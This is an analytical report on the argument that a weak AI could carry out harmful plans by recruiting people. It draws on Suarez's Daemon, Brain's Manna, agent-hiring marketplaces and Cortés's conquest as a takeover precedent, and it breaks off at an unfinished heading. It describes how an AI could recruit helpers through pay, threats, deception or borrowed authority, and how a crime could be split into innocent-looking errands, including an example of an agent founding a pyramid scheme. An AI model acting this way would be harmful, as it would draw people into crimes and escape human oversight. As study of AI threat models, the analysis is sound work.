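# How a weak AI could act through people: the argument, the novel Daemon, and the real cases

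## The argument that a weak AI could act through people

One argument about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) is that an AI that cannot carry out a harmful plan alone might still succeed if it can get people to do the rest. Computer programs can send messages, move money and control other software, but many tasks still need a person, such as carrying a box, signing a lease or unlocking a door. The AI could get people to do these tasks by ordinary means, such as paying them a wage or sending them a letter that looks official.

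Here, a "weak AI" is an AI that could not carry out a given plan alone. It may be a fixed set of rules or an AI agent, which is a language model that uses tools such as a browser, email or a payment account to pursue a goal over many steps. Whether a program is weak depends on the plan. For example, a program that can't burgle a warehouse alone may still be able to forge the warehouse's invoices. A "human helper" is a person who carries out a step of an AI's plan, knowingly or not.

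Much of the writing about AI takeover assumes much more capable AI. Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, is about AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Karnofsky estimates that whoever built the first such system could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year. Those AIs would recruit human allies too, but they would also be able to hack, research weapons and draw on their numbers.

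The weak-AI version of the argument owes most to Daniel Suarez, a software consultant whose novel *Daemon* (2006) imagines a program that recruits people and gives them tasks. The novel describes the program as narrow AI, "a collection of specific rules" rather than a thinking machine (quoted on the review site Mal Warwick on Books). In *Daemon: Bot-mediated Reality*, a talk at the Long Now Foundation in San Francisco, Suarez (2008) compared such programs to parasites, which can be dangerous without being clever. He also had a worry that went beyond recruitment. Bots already set credit scores and read number plates, and he feared that automation would let a few people run society while the rest could make no important decisions. Stray, in *Weak AI Will Win*, took from the talk that humanity could lose control well before any conscious machine appears, because people already let software make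 their decisions.

### The four premises

The argument needs four premises.

1. People can do what the program cannot: move objects, sign papers, enter buildings, vouch for others.
2. A program can get people to act without being very intelligent.
3. The program can tell whether people did the tasks, and can combine the results.
4. Enough people continue for long enough despite errors, doubt and resistance.

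If all four are true, the danger an AI poses depends on its own abilities and on those of the people who comply. Someone who tested only the program would then underestimate the danger, though people disagree about by how much.

Few people dispute that humans could supply the abilities a weak AI lacks. *Memetic Judo #2*, an online list of ways an AI could affect the physical world, credits Karl von Wendt with a short version of the argument: if an AI could not change the world without a body, neither could a dictator, who cannot invade a country alone. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a legal paper on agents that hire people to commit crimes, adds that such an agent gains the use of human senses as well as human hands, since a courier can report that the food smells bad. Firms that sell AI assistants already use people this way. The start-up Wajo has people make its phone calls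 and solve the CAPTCHA puzzles that websites use to block programs, according to CNBC reporting relayed by the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg in *Зад вашия AI агент все пак може да стои човек*.

How much intelligence a program needs to get people to act for it depends on the systems already in place. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) describes how attackers who needed accomplices previously had to find them through dark-web forums, encrypted messages or personal contacts. These methods are slow, and a marketplace that software can use directly removes most of that work. It supplies a pool of willing strangers and an escrow service, which holds the money until the job is done, so an agent with an account there does not have to be persuasive.

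A weak AI may not have to lie much either. Krook describes an agent that divides a crime into errands, so that one person rents a van and another drives it somewhere, and neither errand is illegal or even odd. But dividing up the plan takes more skill than posting a job, and the second premise covers only the recruiting. The plan may come from the model, its user, or a programmer who wrote it years earlier, and a weak AI looks much more threatening if a capable person has made the plan in advance.

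Checking the work is harder. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) reviewed research and technical specifications available by the end of August 2026 and found no general protocol for recruiting, paying, prioritising and verifying arbitrary human work. Marketplaces offer a partial substitute, in which the worker submits evidence and the agent inspects it before releasing the money. That evidence may be incomplete, since a photograph of a parcel on a doorstep doesn't show what is inside.

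A plan that relies on several helpers is much more likely to work if the program can notice failures and hire replacements. Zhu and Cai point out that an agent that succeeds with probability *p* on one run will succeed *k* times in a row with probability *p*^*k*, if the errors are independent. The same formula applies to a plan of *k* steps, each done by a different helper. If a plan has ten steps and each helper succeeds nine times in ten, the whole plan works with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. If the program notices every failure and can hire one equally reliable replacement for each step, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the plan about 90% of the time. This calculation assumes that a failed step has no consequence except a second fee, which is false if a helper goes to the police.

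This is why the argument depends so heavily on its fourth premise. Every helper is a possible witness, and agents give their helpers reasons for doubt. *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks* (UA.News, citing TechCrunch) reports that the most advanced agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta failed more than a third of their attempts in ShellBench, a test of everyday office and household tasks. The highest-scoring model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three identical runs of a task less than half the time. People who get muddled instructions from an employer they have never met may ask questions or stop working.

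Those who think people would carry on can point to human precedents. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, mentions crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. The comparison is fair in that a jailed boss also relies on other people for physical action. But he goes to prison with lieutenants who know him and a reputation for what happens to people who disobey. He acquired both in person, and an AI would have to get them some other way.

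### Why people comply

People do what someone else tells them for four reasons: payment, threat, belief and the other person's official position. A courier takes a parcel across town because a company pays for the trip. A driver pays a parking fine because a larger one will follow if she doesn't. A volunteer spends Saturday handing out leaflets because he believes in the cause. A traveller opens her suitcase because a customs officer tells her to, and she would do the same for any other officer on duty. Real cases often mix these reasons. A soldier, for example, may serve both for the salary and because an officer has the authority to give him orders.

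Earlier writers drew up similar lists. The page at If Anyone Builds It lists paying, blackmailing, tricking or just asking people, and Cold Takes lists manipulation, deception, threats and promises of better treatment later. A trick works through belief, and a promise of better treatment is a deferred payment. Neither list includes the authority of an office. That is a serious omission for a weak AI, because the holder of an office needs very little to be obeyed. For example, travelers open their suitcases for a customs officer even if the officer is not charming and is wrong about what is inside.

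Social authority is whatever makes people treat an instruction as one to follow. It can come from an official position, a reputation or a belief that a group shares. Payment and threats can work without it, but they must be credible. The courier need not respect the customer, but he must expect to be paid, just as the driver must expect the larger fine. A stranger with no reputation has to get that credibility from another source, such as an escrow service.

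### The human in the loop and the human helper

The phrase "human in the loop" usually means nearly the opposite of a human helper. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, define human oversight as the mechanisms people use to monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. They trace the idea of a human in the loop to several older fields. In aviation the person was there to prevent harm, in debates on autonomous weapons to authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning to supply feedback for training. In at least the first two roles, the machine acts and the person can stop it.

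When an AI works through people, it assigns the task and a person carries it out. An article quoted on the blog Daily Planet describes people in this position as "less in the loop and more on call". That person may be unable to see the plan, or to stop it except by refusing to do their part.

In practice, a person who is supposed to oversee an AI can end up helping it act. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated requests for permission stop paying attention to what they approve. Permission, like a signature, is something a program may lack and a person can supply. A supervisor who clicks "approve" without reading supplies it without exercising any oversight.

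### Tools, plans and accidents

News stories about people who act on an AI's instructions often fail to distinguish three situations: a person uses an AI as a tool, an AI pursues a plan through people, and people follow a system that has no plan.

The most familiar case is people using an AI as a tool. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Chinese hackers had used Claude against about thirty targets and had succeeded in a few cases. Claude did most of the work, according to Krook, but the hackers built the attack framework and chose the goal.

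Krook gives an invented example of an AI that pursues its own plan through people. A user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people online to found the company and organise the meetings. The user supplied a lawful goal and is horrified by the result; the agent came up with the criminal plan. In an intermediate case, a user wants a bank robbed and leaves the agent to work out the steps and hire the driver. The agent is then the user's tool while also acting through the driver.

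AI output can send people somewhere without anyone planning it. Euronews (2026) reported in January 2026 that an AI-generated article on a tour operator's website had sent tourists to Weldborough, a remote place in Tasmania, to look for hot springs that have never existed. The article promised a "tranquil haven", according to Ralphs (2026), who covered the story for CNN. The case somewhat supports the idea that moving people takes little intelligence. It is no evidence for the third or fourth premise, since no program checked whether the tourists arrived or made any further use of them.

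It can be hard for an outsider to tell whether an AI or a person is behind a job. A photograph in *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) shows a person in central Budapest with a sign that reads "An AI hired me for this job". The job came through RentAHuman, a marketplace that lets AI agents hire people, but the artist Peter Weiler had posted it, according to iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas*. RentAHuman's founder told reporters that people who run or use agents post most of the jobs, and the label on each job depends on what the user declares.

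### How weak the AI agents of late 2026 are

AI agents have no bodies, and they are poor at controlling robots. The San Francisco start-up Dimensional paid people $20 an hour to walk robot dogs through the city and compared the results with those of AI agents controlling the same machines. Its founder concluded that agents are "still very bad at controlling hardware", according to a New York Times report cited in Mint's *AI is forcing companies for layoffs, job cuts*. This was one company's trial, but Zhu and Cai reach a similar view from the research literature. They write that robots and automated laboratories work within set bounds, but there is no good evidence yet that they work reliably in open environments without supervision.

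Agents also have no legal standing. Krook notes that the law treats an AI as software or property, so it can't be a party to a crime or a defendant. In his pyramid scheme example, the hired people establish the company.

Agents do write and test code, however, and software suits them because tests and version histories let them or their users see whether a change worked. Krook judges that without agents, the 2025 hacking campaign would have taken a whole team of human hackers. By the definition above, these agents are weak for a plan that needs something physical, such as a van, but may not be weak for one that needs only access to a computer system.

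An AI's access is also separate from its skill. Zhu and Cai observe that a user can give a weak model broad credentials, and that a model that reasons well may have no authority to act. An agent with its user's payment details and an account on a labour marketplace can start hiring people even if it does everything else badly.

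## Daemon: a fictional program that recruits people and gives them tasks

Suarez got the idea for *Daemon* from his work designing database systems for companies. In Techland's *An Interview with Daniel Suarez*, he recalled noticing that an algorithm he was working on "tells a thousand people what to do". This led him to think that someone could do a great deal unnoticed by putting bots in the right places. He self-published the novel in 2006 under a pen name because he wasn't sure he wanted his clients to know that he was writing about hacking while he worked on their networks. He first wrote *Daemon* and its sequel, *Freedom™* (2010), as one 1,135-page book, and it makes sense to treat the two together because the program works so differently by the end.

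Matthew Sobol, the chief technology officer of a successful game company, is dying of brain cancer. He leaves behind a program, the Daemon, that watches the internet for news of his death. (In computing, a daemon is a program that runs in the background and acts when certain events occur.) When his obituary appears, the program kills two programmers who unknowingly helped to write it, moves Sobol's money offshore and spreads through company networks. It frames Peter Sebeck, the detective on the case, as the inventor of a hoax. Some officials know that the program is real, but the US government still tries to execute Sebeck. The program fakes his death and sends him on a quest. By the second book it has millions of followers, many of them in towns with their own farms and workshops. An alliance of officials and private companies tries to seize control of the program and fails.

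### The task loop

In 2011 Frank Rieger interviewed Suarez for the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, a German newspaper. Rieger thought the Daemon "implausibly accurate" and asked whether such a program would require a breakthrough in software. Suarez said an incremental advance would be enough, because the Daemon is basically a logic tree, a branching set of rules like "if this happens, do that". Copies of its parts run on many computers, so destroying some of them does not stop it. Its first three goals are to infect company networks, gain human followers, and manage them so that they complete tasks. It finds possible followers through consumer data and social networks.

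The program manages its followers through a task loop, in which it issues a task, offers a reward or makes a threat, checks the result and issues the next task. It checks results by scanning several public news feeds for signs that someone has done the task. RentAHuman and similar marketplaces now let AI agents run much the same loop.

The framing of Sebeck shows how one task goes through the loop. Anji Anderson is a television reporter who has just lost her job. According to *From Parasite to Symbiont* (2025), a literary study of the two novels, the program hires her as a consultant through Daedalus Research, a company it presumably owns, and pays her more than she has ever earned. Her task is to pursue stories that help the program, including one that Sebeck is behind the killings. On Suarez's account of the mechanism, the program would check her work by scanning the news for reports linking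 Sebeck to the crimes. Once enough appear, it can move to the next branch of the tree. The trick works, and according to Kevin Carson, who reviewed both books in 2010, the press and the government largely lose interest in what they take to be a hoax.

Anderson's task is unusually easy to check, because a reporter's work appears in the news. A program could also check some other tasks from data. In one episode, the Daemon's followers murder thousands of spammers around the world, and the volume of spam falls by 80%. Software could measure that drop without being able to identify the murders. But many tasks leave no public trace. Carson mentions a machine shop that modifies cars and motorcycles to the Daemon's specifications, and faulty brakes on one of those cars would not appear in the news.

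Suarez says the program does not understand the events it monitors and relies on its human network as "its eyes and ears". So people do much of the checking as well as much of the work. This makes the program simpler, but it then depends on people to report honestly whether they finished the job, and they may have a reason to lie.

### Games, ranks and votes

Most of the early recruits come from Sobol's online games. Hidden scripts in the games select players for their skill and certain personality traits, and Carson notes that a disproportionate number of the thousands selected are misfits and sociopaths. Palo Alto Networks' *The Cybersecurity Canon* (2014), a review on the computer security company's blog, argues that games are a sensible place to look for recruits because experienced players have learned to organise large groups of people around the world, judge their strengths and weaknesses,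 and plan operations. The reviewer cites a January 2014 battle in the space game Eve Online, in which more than 5,000 players took part and lost virtual ships worth over $200,000 in real money.

The program tests its best candidates further. Brian Gragg, an identity thief who later takes the name Loki, beats a hidden level in one of Sobol's games and then has to break into the computer network of a remote building. He cracks the wireless password, finds a locked-down web server and breaks into that too. A test like this suits a simple program because the program only has to check whether Gragg got into the server, which takes no judgement. Predicting whether he will be reliable afterwards is harder, and the program has little evidence for that except a personality profile.

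Recruits join the Darknet, a private network that only the program's followers can use. They wear glasses that lay a virtual world, D-Space, over the physical one, using the GPS grid as a map. Instructions can appear in front of them, such as the glowing blue line that Sebeck follows across the country on his quest.

Each member has a level, up to 200. Members rise by completing quests, and higher levels unlock more powerful devices and abilities. TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling, lists remote-controlled weapons and "curses" that ruin a person's credit rating among these. Members also have a reputation score, which reflects what other members think of them and is visible to anyone wearing the glasses. Loki reaches level 56 but has a poor reputation because the others fear and dislike him. When he attacks a ranch and kills civilians, members give him so many negative ratings that an avatar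 created by the community cuts his level to 10.

This system lets the program reward people easily, since a promotion is only a change to a record. It also helps strangers work together. Two members who have never met can see each other's scores and decide whether to cooperate, much as buyers and sellers do on an online marketplace.

At first all the tasks come from Sobol. As members gain power, they start to issue and manage tasks themselves and add branches to the logic tree. Suarez told Rieger that by the time the Daemon has millions of followers, it is no longer what Sobol envisioned. When Rieger asked whether self-improving algorithms might soon do the intellectual work of writing software, Suarez pointed instead to crowd-sourcing, in which many people each contribute a little of the work. In his view, the "self-improving algorithm" is the labour of people inside a reputation system.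 The Daemon relies on its members' votes, rather than its own judgment, to decide whether a change is good.

The software can stay as simple as it was on the day Sobol died while the whole system becomes more capable, because each new member brings skills and ideas. This is probably the most useful idea in the novels for the weak-AI argument.

But votes measure what members approve of, which may differ from what works. Suarez adds that the system will richly reward people who improve it and kill people who try to wreck it. A program that doesn't understand events can't tell which people are doing which, so members have to decide that as well. A member who could be killed for a bad suggestion may prefer not to suggest anything.

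### Why each recruit complies

Anderson works mainly for payment. Gragg gets powerful equipment, but the program recruits him with a recorded message in which Sobol tells him that society threw him away and that Sobol sees promise in him. Gragg had given up on himself, so this may matter more to him than pay.

Charles Mosely, a former drug dealer in prison for murder, also gets something he could not have bought. The program arranges his transfer to a minimum-security prison and then his release, and later it finds his missing son and has other followers raise him. These are rewards, but Mosely must also wonder what would happen to his freedom and his son if he quit, since both depend on the program. The prison staff help the program too, without ever learning that they have. They presumably move and release Mosely because the orders appear to come from an official authority.

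Sebeck starts under something close to a threat, because the program has destroyed his career and faked his death, and he has nowhere else to go. By the end of *Freedom™* he has become a believer in the world that the Daemon's followers are building. *From Parasite to Symbiont* raises the question of whether he is still choosing or "merely performing compatibility", which the novels leave partly open.

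Company executives comply because of threats. In a video, Sobol tells them that the program controls their computer systems and will wipe their data if they contact the authorities. According to Palo Alto Networks, many refuse and lose everything, including their backups. The firms that give in pay a small share of their revenue to the Darknet, and Sobol promises that they will take market share from the firms that resisted. Their employees can go on following their managers' instructions, so the program benefits from the managers' authority without holding a position in the company.

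Most of the later members are ordinary people drawn by an idealistic vision of a better life. Some also have practical reasons. Hank Fossen, an Iowa farmer, is fighting a lawsuit from an agricultural company, and his daughter tells him the suit will go away now that they have "level 4 legal protection" from the network.

No single reason for obeying the program would have been enough to build the whole network. Money and threats work quickly on people who have never heard of Sobol, but the program has to keep paying and watching them. Belief takes longer to build, but believers do unpaid work, such as inventing new tasks. Levels eventually carry a kind of authority of their own, so members follow a high-ranking stranger because of the rank.

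### The advantages Suarez gives the program

The Daemon starts with resources that most programs would lack. Natalie Philips, a code-breaker at the US National Security Agency, reports that tens of millions of dollars left Sobol's accounts just after he died, along with money from large credit lines he had taken out in the preceding months. Carson notes that even she greatly underestimates the program's abilities. The Daemon soon controls thousands of companies. It also has booby-traps that Sobol built before he died and, later, driverless cars and armed robotic motorcycles that can kill people without human help. The Daemon is therefore only partly a weak AI, because it needs people for most of its plan but can carry out some of its threats alone.

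The Daemon's most important advantage is the plan. In the novel, a program can get people to act without being very intelligent, but largely because an intelligent man, Sobol, did the persuading in advance. He recorded the speech that wins over Gragg and the one that frightens the executives. The story illustrates how a simple program could deliver a clever person's messages to the right people at the right time, but it gives much less reason to think that the program could come up with them.

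Rieger suspected that Sobol would have needed supernatural powers to write and test all that software. Suarez agreed that one person couldn't have done it, but said that this is true of most software, and that Sobol had used many developers who didn't know what their work was for. This answers the objection about labour fairly well, but it doesn't explain how Sobol could predict what everyone would do after his death. The Palo Alto Networks reviewer, who loved the books, had to suspend disbelief to accept that Sobol could anticipate every major response over three years and that his countermeasures would all work "without a glitch".

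If the program's opponents have three plausible responses at each of ten stages, a complete logic tree needs 3^10, or 59,049, final branches. Sobol could save work by writing general rules, but they will fit some situations badly. Crowd-sourcing helps most once the program has many followers, who can add the missing branches. In the early months it has few followers and has to rely on Sobol's guesses. A language model could improvise at that stage instead of following a branch written years before, though it might do so badly.

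The premise that a program can check the work also looks weaker than the plot suggests. The public news in *Daemon* is wrong on the most important points, reporting that the Daemon is a hoax and that Sebeck is dead. The program planted much of this itself, but if it can fool the press, so can its enemies, and a program that doesn't understand the news has few ways to detect false reports.

Something similar happens in *Freedom™*. The Major, an officer working against the Daemon, finds a way into its systems and makes small alterations. Sebeck follows his blue line through enemy territory and walks into a trap, because the instruction looks exactly like the earlier ones and he cannot find out who sent it. Loki, a powerful follower who has just escaped after the Major captured and tortured him, rescues Sebeck. The checking fails, and the system recovers because Loki wants revenge.

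The novel contains little evidence on whether enough people would continue despite the Daemon's errors, because Suarez removed most of it. He told Rieger that he had written scenes in which the Daemon broke down or left followers "marooned in a hopeless logic loop". He considered these scenes accurate but cut them because they distracted from the story. He also said that such failures might be fatal to one process or one person without affecting the whole, because Sobol had tried to avoid any single point of failure.

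That is a good defence of the software, because if one copy of a component crashes, another can take over. But a follower stranded in the middle of a crime may well talk to the police or to other followers. A few such people might do no harm to a network of millions, but they could do a lot of harm to one with a few dozen members. The cut scenes would have shown how followers respond when the program fails them. Without those scenes, readers mostly see the Daemon's helpers when helping it works.

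### Who controls the Daemon

Loki denies that the program controls its members. He tells Philips that she is wrong to think they obey it "like automatons", and that the Darknet "is just a reflection of the people in it". Giguère (2013), in *A New Hegemonic Hope*, takes this denial seriously. Giguère interprets the Daemon's power as its ability to motivate people whom the economy has treated badly to use their own creativity. He also asks whether "motivate" here means guiding people or seducing them into giving up their own judgement.

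The plot partly supports Loki. The first recruits, many of them violent, spend their time building fighting vehicles. When millions of ordinary people join, the same network turns to farming, renewable energy and local manufacturing. The membership changes more than the software does. The members also restrain Loki, which automatons would not have done.

On the other hand, Loki is one of the program's most powerful operatives when he says this, and he enjoys the work. The executives who pay under threat would describe the arrangement differently. Members also choose within limits that Sobol set. He chose the first recruits, designed the ranks, and decided that the old order had to end. According to Carson, the new society was Sobol's objective from the beginning, so its members may be freely carrying out a plan he made before he died.

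In his 2008 Long Now talk, Suarez raised a similar worry, that bots would let a few people run society. In *Daniel Suarez, "Daemon"*, a summary written for the foundation, Saffo (2008) says the worst case is that people lose control of the bots altogether, for example because the only person who knows a company's password dies. Sobol causes this deliberately. Nobody can change his mind or arrest him after his death, and his instructions keep running.

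In the talk, Suarez proposed a remedy that looks a lot like the Darknet: a new encrypted network that only verified humans could enter, tools to help people identify bots in the physical world, and a few tame bots to assist. In the novels, a bot builds the Darknet and kills many people in the process. Suarez told Techland that he wanted readers to see the Daemon as a villain at first and then ask whether the existing powers were worse. He added that the book was "not a how-to manual".

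The danger in the talk also differs from the danger in the novels, and the difference matters for the argument about weak AI. Suarez told Techland that efficiency undermines democracy because an efficient system needs fewer people to run it. When rulers need few people, few are in a position to refuse. The Daemon needs millions of helpers, and each of them could stop. Its power lasts as long as they think that helping is in their interest or that stopping is too dangerous.

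### Manna, where the software has no need to hide

Marshall Brain's *Manna* (2003) describes software that directs people without the secrecy, crimes or dead genius of *Daemon*. A fast-food chain called Burger-G pays a consultant to write a program that will replace its restaurant managers. The program, Manna, runs on a PC in the back of the restaurant and talks to employees through headsets. It tells an employee named Jane to put out the "wet floor" cone, and when she says "OK", it gives her the next step. It may then send another employee, Lisa, to inspect the toilets and report anything Jane missed.

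Manna uses the same loop as the Daemon, with much better checking. It gets data from the cash registers and the time clock and tracks where employees are, and customers can press a button if something is wrong. Burger-G's staff also spend about three months fixing bugs in the first restaurant, the kind of help Sobol's program could not openly ask for.

In Brain's story, Manna has the employer's authority and payroll from the start, so it doesn't need to persuade anyone. The narrator finds the headset creepy for a day or so, then decides it makes the job easier. The threats come later, when version 3.0 starts firing people. By version 4.0, the Manna systems at different companies share performance records, so a worker dismissed by one can hardly find a job anywhere else. By then Manna manages about half the workers in the United States, most of whom earn the minimum wage. They keep working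 because they have no good alternative, and if someone doesn't turn up, the program calls a replacement.

Brain's story is also fiction, and a convenient one, since the software works almost perfectly after those three months. But its premises are less demanding than those of *Daemon*. It needs an employer that wants cheaper management and workers who need the wages. Ride-hailing companies already use software to assign work to drivers. Burger-G also remains in charge of Manna, at least at first, and its founder gets very rich. Manna is therefore a tool that a company uses on its employees, which is closer than the Daemon to what Suarez warned about in his talk.

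## Cortés in Mexico: a small force that won through local allies

A novelist can decide that people will cooperate with a program. For evidence about real people, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, looked at three European conquests of the early sixteenth century in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020). He argued that an AI could take over the world without being stronger than everyone else combined. He later listed the post among the three most worth reading in his collection *Takeoff and Takeover in the Past and Future*.

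The three conquerors are Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean. Each started with far fewer people and resources than the societies he attacked, had a lot to learn about them, and spent part of his time fighting other Europeans. Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors' weapons and diplomacy were better than their opponents', but not much better. The conquerors won largely by exploiting existing quarrels. He suggests that an AI might do something similar by advising one human faction until it wins, and that the AI advisers might be the faction's real rulers by then.

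### From the coast to the siege

Kokotajlo took his account of the conquest, including the figures, from Wikipedia. Cortés landed in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, in defiance of his superiors. He destroyed his ships so his men could not retreat. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 in its capital, Tenochtitlan, on an island in a lake.

On the march inland Cortés fought some local groups and allied with others who resented Aztec rule, so his army grew even as Spaniards died. His most important ally was Tlaxcala, a state hostile to the Aztecs. He could negotiate with his allies only through interpreters such as Malintzin, a teenager whom the Spaniards held as a slave and who had little choice about helping them.

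The Aztec emperor, Moctezuma, received Cortés warily in Tenochtitlan. Cortés then took him hostage in his own palace and ruled the city through him. This part of the story most resembles a weak AI borrowing social authority. Cortés had no standing with the people of Tenochtitlan, but they were used to obeying their emperor, so he needed to control only one man. Lecture notes from the University of Warwick list centralised Indigenous government among the explanations for Spanish success, along with providence, technology, disease and division.

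How well this worked is uncertain. In *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (2024), a review of eight recent books, Jason Dyck notes that many histories of the conquest simply rework Cortés's letters. Cortés had disobeyed his superiors, so he had good reason to claim in those letters that he was already in control.

A Spanish force twice the size of Cortés's landed to arrest him. He marched to the coast with most of his men, defeated it and took the survivors into his own army. *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, which draws on Kokotajlo's later reading, reports that the Spaniards left behind massacred Aztec nobles at a festival while Cortés was away. The city rose against them. Soon after Cortés returned, the inhabitants besieged him in the palace. According to Kokotajlo, the Spaniards murdered Moctezuma and fought their way out at night in mid-1520, with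 heavy losses.

The survivors took shelter in Tlaxcala. From there, Cortés and the Tlaxcalans started a general uprising against the Aztecs. Many city-states stayed loyal to Tenochtitlan, some tried to remain neutral, and some joined Cortés and later abandoned him. Smallpox was killing people on all sides.

The final assault began in May 1521. Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannons, 13 boats and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors. The defenders had 400 boats and between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors. The chronicles do little to narrow these ranges, since Spaniards tended to ignore or undercount the Indigenous people who fought beside them. An article on Oxford University Press's blog (2021) gives only "tens of thousands" as the number of Mesoamericans who contributed to the conquest as guides, warriors and translators.

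Kokotajlo's figures give between 80 and 200 allied warriors for every Spaniard, so the Spaniards were about 1% of the army that took Tenochtitlan. The estimated size ranges for that army and the one defending the city overlap, so either may have been larger. The siege is therefore not an example of a small force defeating a much larger one. Cortés's achievement, if it was his, was to have a large army on his side by then.

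### Whose war it was

Many historians doubt that the victory was Cortés's. The eight books in Dyck's review examine how people from many groups formed alliances, each for their own reasons, and reject the old question of how a few Spaniards defeated an empire. Stefan Rinke, who wrote one of the books, says the Totonacs and the Tlaxcalans joined the Spaniards because the Spaniards were useful for their own political goals. He regards the fall of Tenochtitlan as the culmination of a larger Mesoamerican war. Matthew Restall, whose *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* did much to popularise this view, now criticises even his own phrase "native allies" because, he says, it puts the Spaniards at the centre when many local leaders forged the alliances themselves.

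Historians have also rejected an older explanation, that the Aztecs deferred to the Spaniards because they took them for gods. Camilla Townsend's *Burying the White Gods* (2003) traces the story to Francisco López de Gómara, who had been Cortés's chaplain and secretary but had never been to the Americas. He was one of the first to make the claim in print, in 1552. Kokotajlo doesn't rely on the story either. He writes that the idea circulated among the Aztecs for a while but most didn't take it seriously.

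The Tlaxcalans fought because they wanted Tenochtitlan defeated and Cortés offered them a better chance of winning. Payment is the closest of the four reasons for compliance, but it fits poorly because Cortés did not have to pay them to want this. He was more like a useful newcomer to a coalition than an employer assigning a task. If Rinke is right, asking how Cortés got the Tlaxcalans to carry out his plan is misleading, because they had a plan too.

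Kokotajlo asks why no ambitious local ruler played the Spaniards off against each other and came out on top. Something like this did happen for a while, when Tlaxcala used Spanish soldiers to help defeat its old enemy. Rinke adds that life briefly improved for some of the empire's former subjects. But the Spaniards later broke their treaties and took control of the whole region. The allies were right that Cortés would help them win, but they misjudged what he and the Spaniards who followed him would do afterwards, or perhaps had no good way to prevent it.

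This objection weakens the claim that Cortés directed events, but part of Kokotajlo's warning still holds. People who understand the task in front of them may still help a dangerous party because doing so serves their own interests. An AI that offered one side an advantage in an existing conflict might need very little persuasion to find helpers. Ending up in charge would be much harder, because the AI's allies would also be trying to take control.

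### Smallpox

Matthew Barnett and another reader objected that the post had underestimated the role of disease. In response, Kokotajlo added the caveat that small forces can win like this "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but he later withdrew it after reading what he called "three giant history books".

He reasoned partly from timing, concluding that Cortés had ruled Mexico for several months before smallpox arrived and that the Spaniards' own massacre then set off the uprising. Disease also killed Cortés's allies, including several prominent Tlaxcalans, and the successor to the Aztec leader who died seemed just as competent. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo put Cortés's chance of winning without the disease at definitely more than 10% and possibly more than 50%.

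But the objection could still be right given these numbers. If Cortés had a 15% chance without smallpox, smallpox may well have decided the war. Kokotajlo also counted as correct his prediction that disease killed "within a factor of 10" as many allies as enemies, although the book he was reading gave no figures. The prediction would be true even if disease killed nine Aztecs for every ally.

The book was by William Prescott, a nineteenth-century American historian. One reader told Kokotajlo that it was a poor guide because Prescott lacked much of the evidence now available. Kokotajlo replied that Prescott was at least mainly trying to recount events, while the newer books the reader recommended set out to prove a thesis. His worry about the newer books is reasonable, but Prescott had a slant too. Dyck describes a tradition, going back to Prescott, in which brave and resourceful Europeans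 are the main actors. A reader of such a history would probably conclude that Cortés's skill mattered more than smallpox or the Tlaxcalans.

Kokotajlo estimates that Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan had. If smallpox had killed nine in ten of the defenders and nobody else, his original force would still have been outnumbered a hundred to one, so he would still have needed allies. Disease may have made an alliance of that size sufficient, since an army that has lost many of its commanders is weaker than an intact army of the same size.

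### How weak Cortés was

Cortés was weak in the sense this report uses for AI, because he and his 500 men could not have taken Tenochtitlan alone. He wasn't weak in other respects, since he had weapons his opponents had never seen and came from a large empire.

Kokotajlo answers the point about weapons with a thought experiment. Suppose Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and left. Kokotajlo doubts they would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country much better. He infers that the conquistadors also had better strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from earlier conquests such as the Canary Islands.

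After his reading he ranked horses as the most important technology, followed by steel armour, steel weapons and guns. He was surprised to learn that a shipbuilder with the expedition had organised a small fleet of brigantines, a type of sailing boat, on the lake around Tenochtitlan. He thought the boats were extremely important and perhaps necessary to win the war. Their importance counts somewhat against the claim that Cortés's technology was only a little better. The Tlaxcalans could supply tens of thousands of warriors, but they presumably couldn't have built that fleet without the shipbuilder.

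Kokotajlo points out that Cortés more or less finished the conquest without support from home, and that the first large Spanish force to follow him had come to arrest him. He concedes that Cortés's claim to represent a powerful state may have been crucial in getting him an audience with Moctezuma. An AI could easily make a similar claim in an email. But Cortés's claim was at least half true, and more Spaniards kept arriving.

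They mattered more after 1521. Restall argues that the conquest was still incomplete at the end of the sixteenth century, and Dyck counts the work of colonial administrators and settlers as part of it. A reader similarly told Kokotajlo that Cortés had toppled a new and very unpopular empire but had nothing like full control of the country. Kokotajlo replied that the important date is when people lose their last realistic chance to drive the invaders out, even if the worst consequences come decades later. That is a sensible way to think about AI takeover, but it is hard to say when that date was in Mexico, and it might never have come if more Spaniards had not kept arriving.

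The objection about Cortés's intelligence is more damaging to the weak-AI argument. Kokotajlo writes that the conquistadors knew which promises they could break, which outrages people would tolerate and how to talk their way out of hopeless situations. Those are difficult judgements, very different from the fixed rules of Suarez's Daemon. Kokotajlo's post is about a capable AI with few resources, so its argument can be right without being much evidence about an AI that is bad at planning.

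Kokotajlo says that if the conquistadors weren't especially cunning, his conclusion is even stronger, because an AI would not need to be cunning either. This follows only if the other causes of their success would also be available to an AI. If Cortés succeeded because of smallpox and a widely hated empire, an AI of modest ability would have to wait for similar luck.

### Pizarro, Afonso and the attempts that failed

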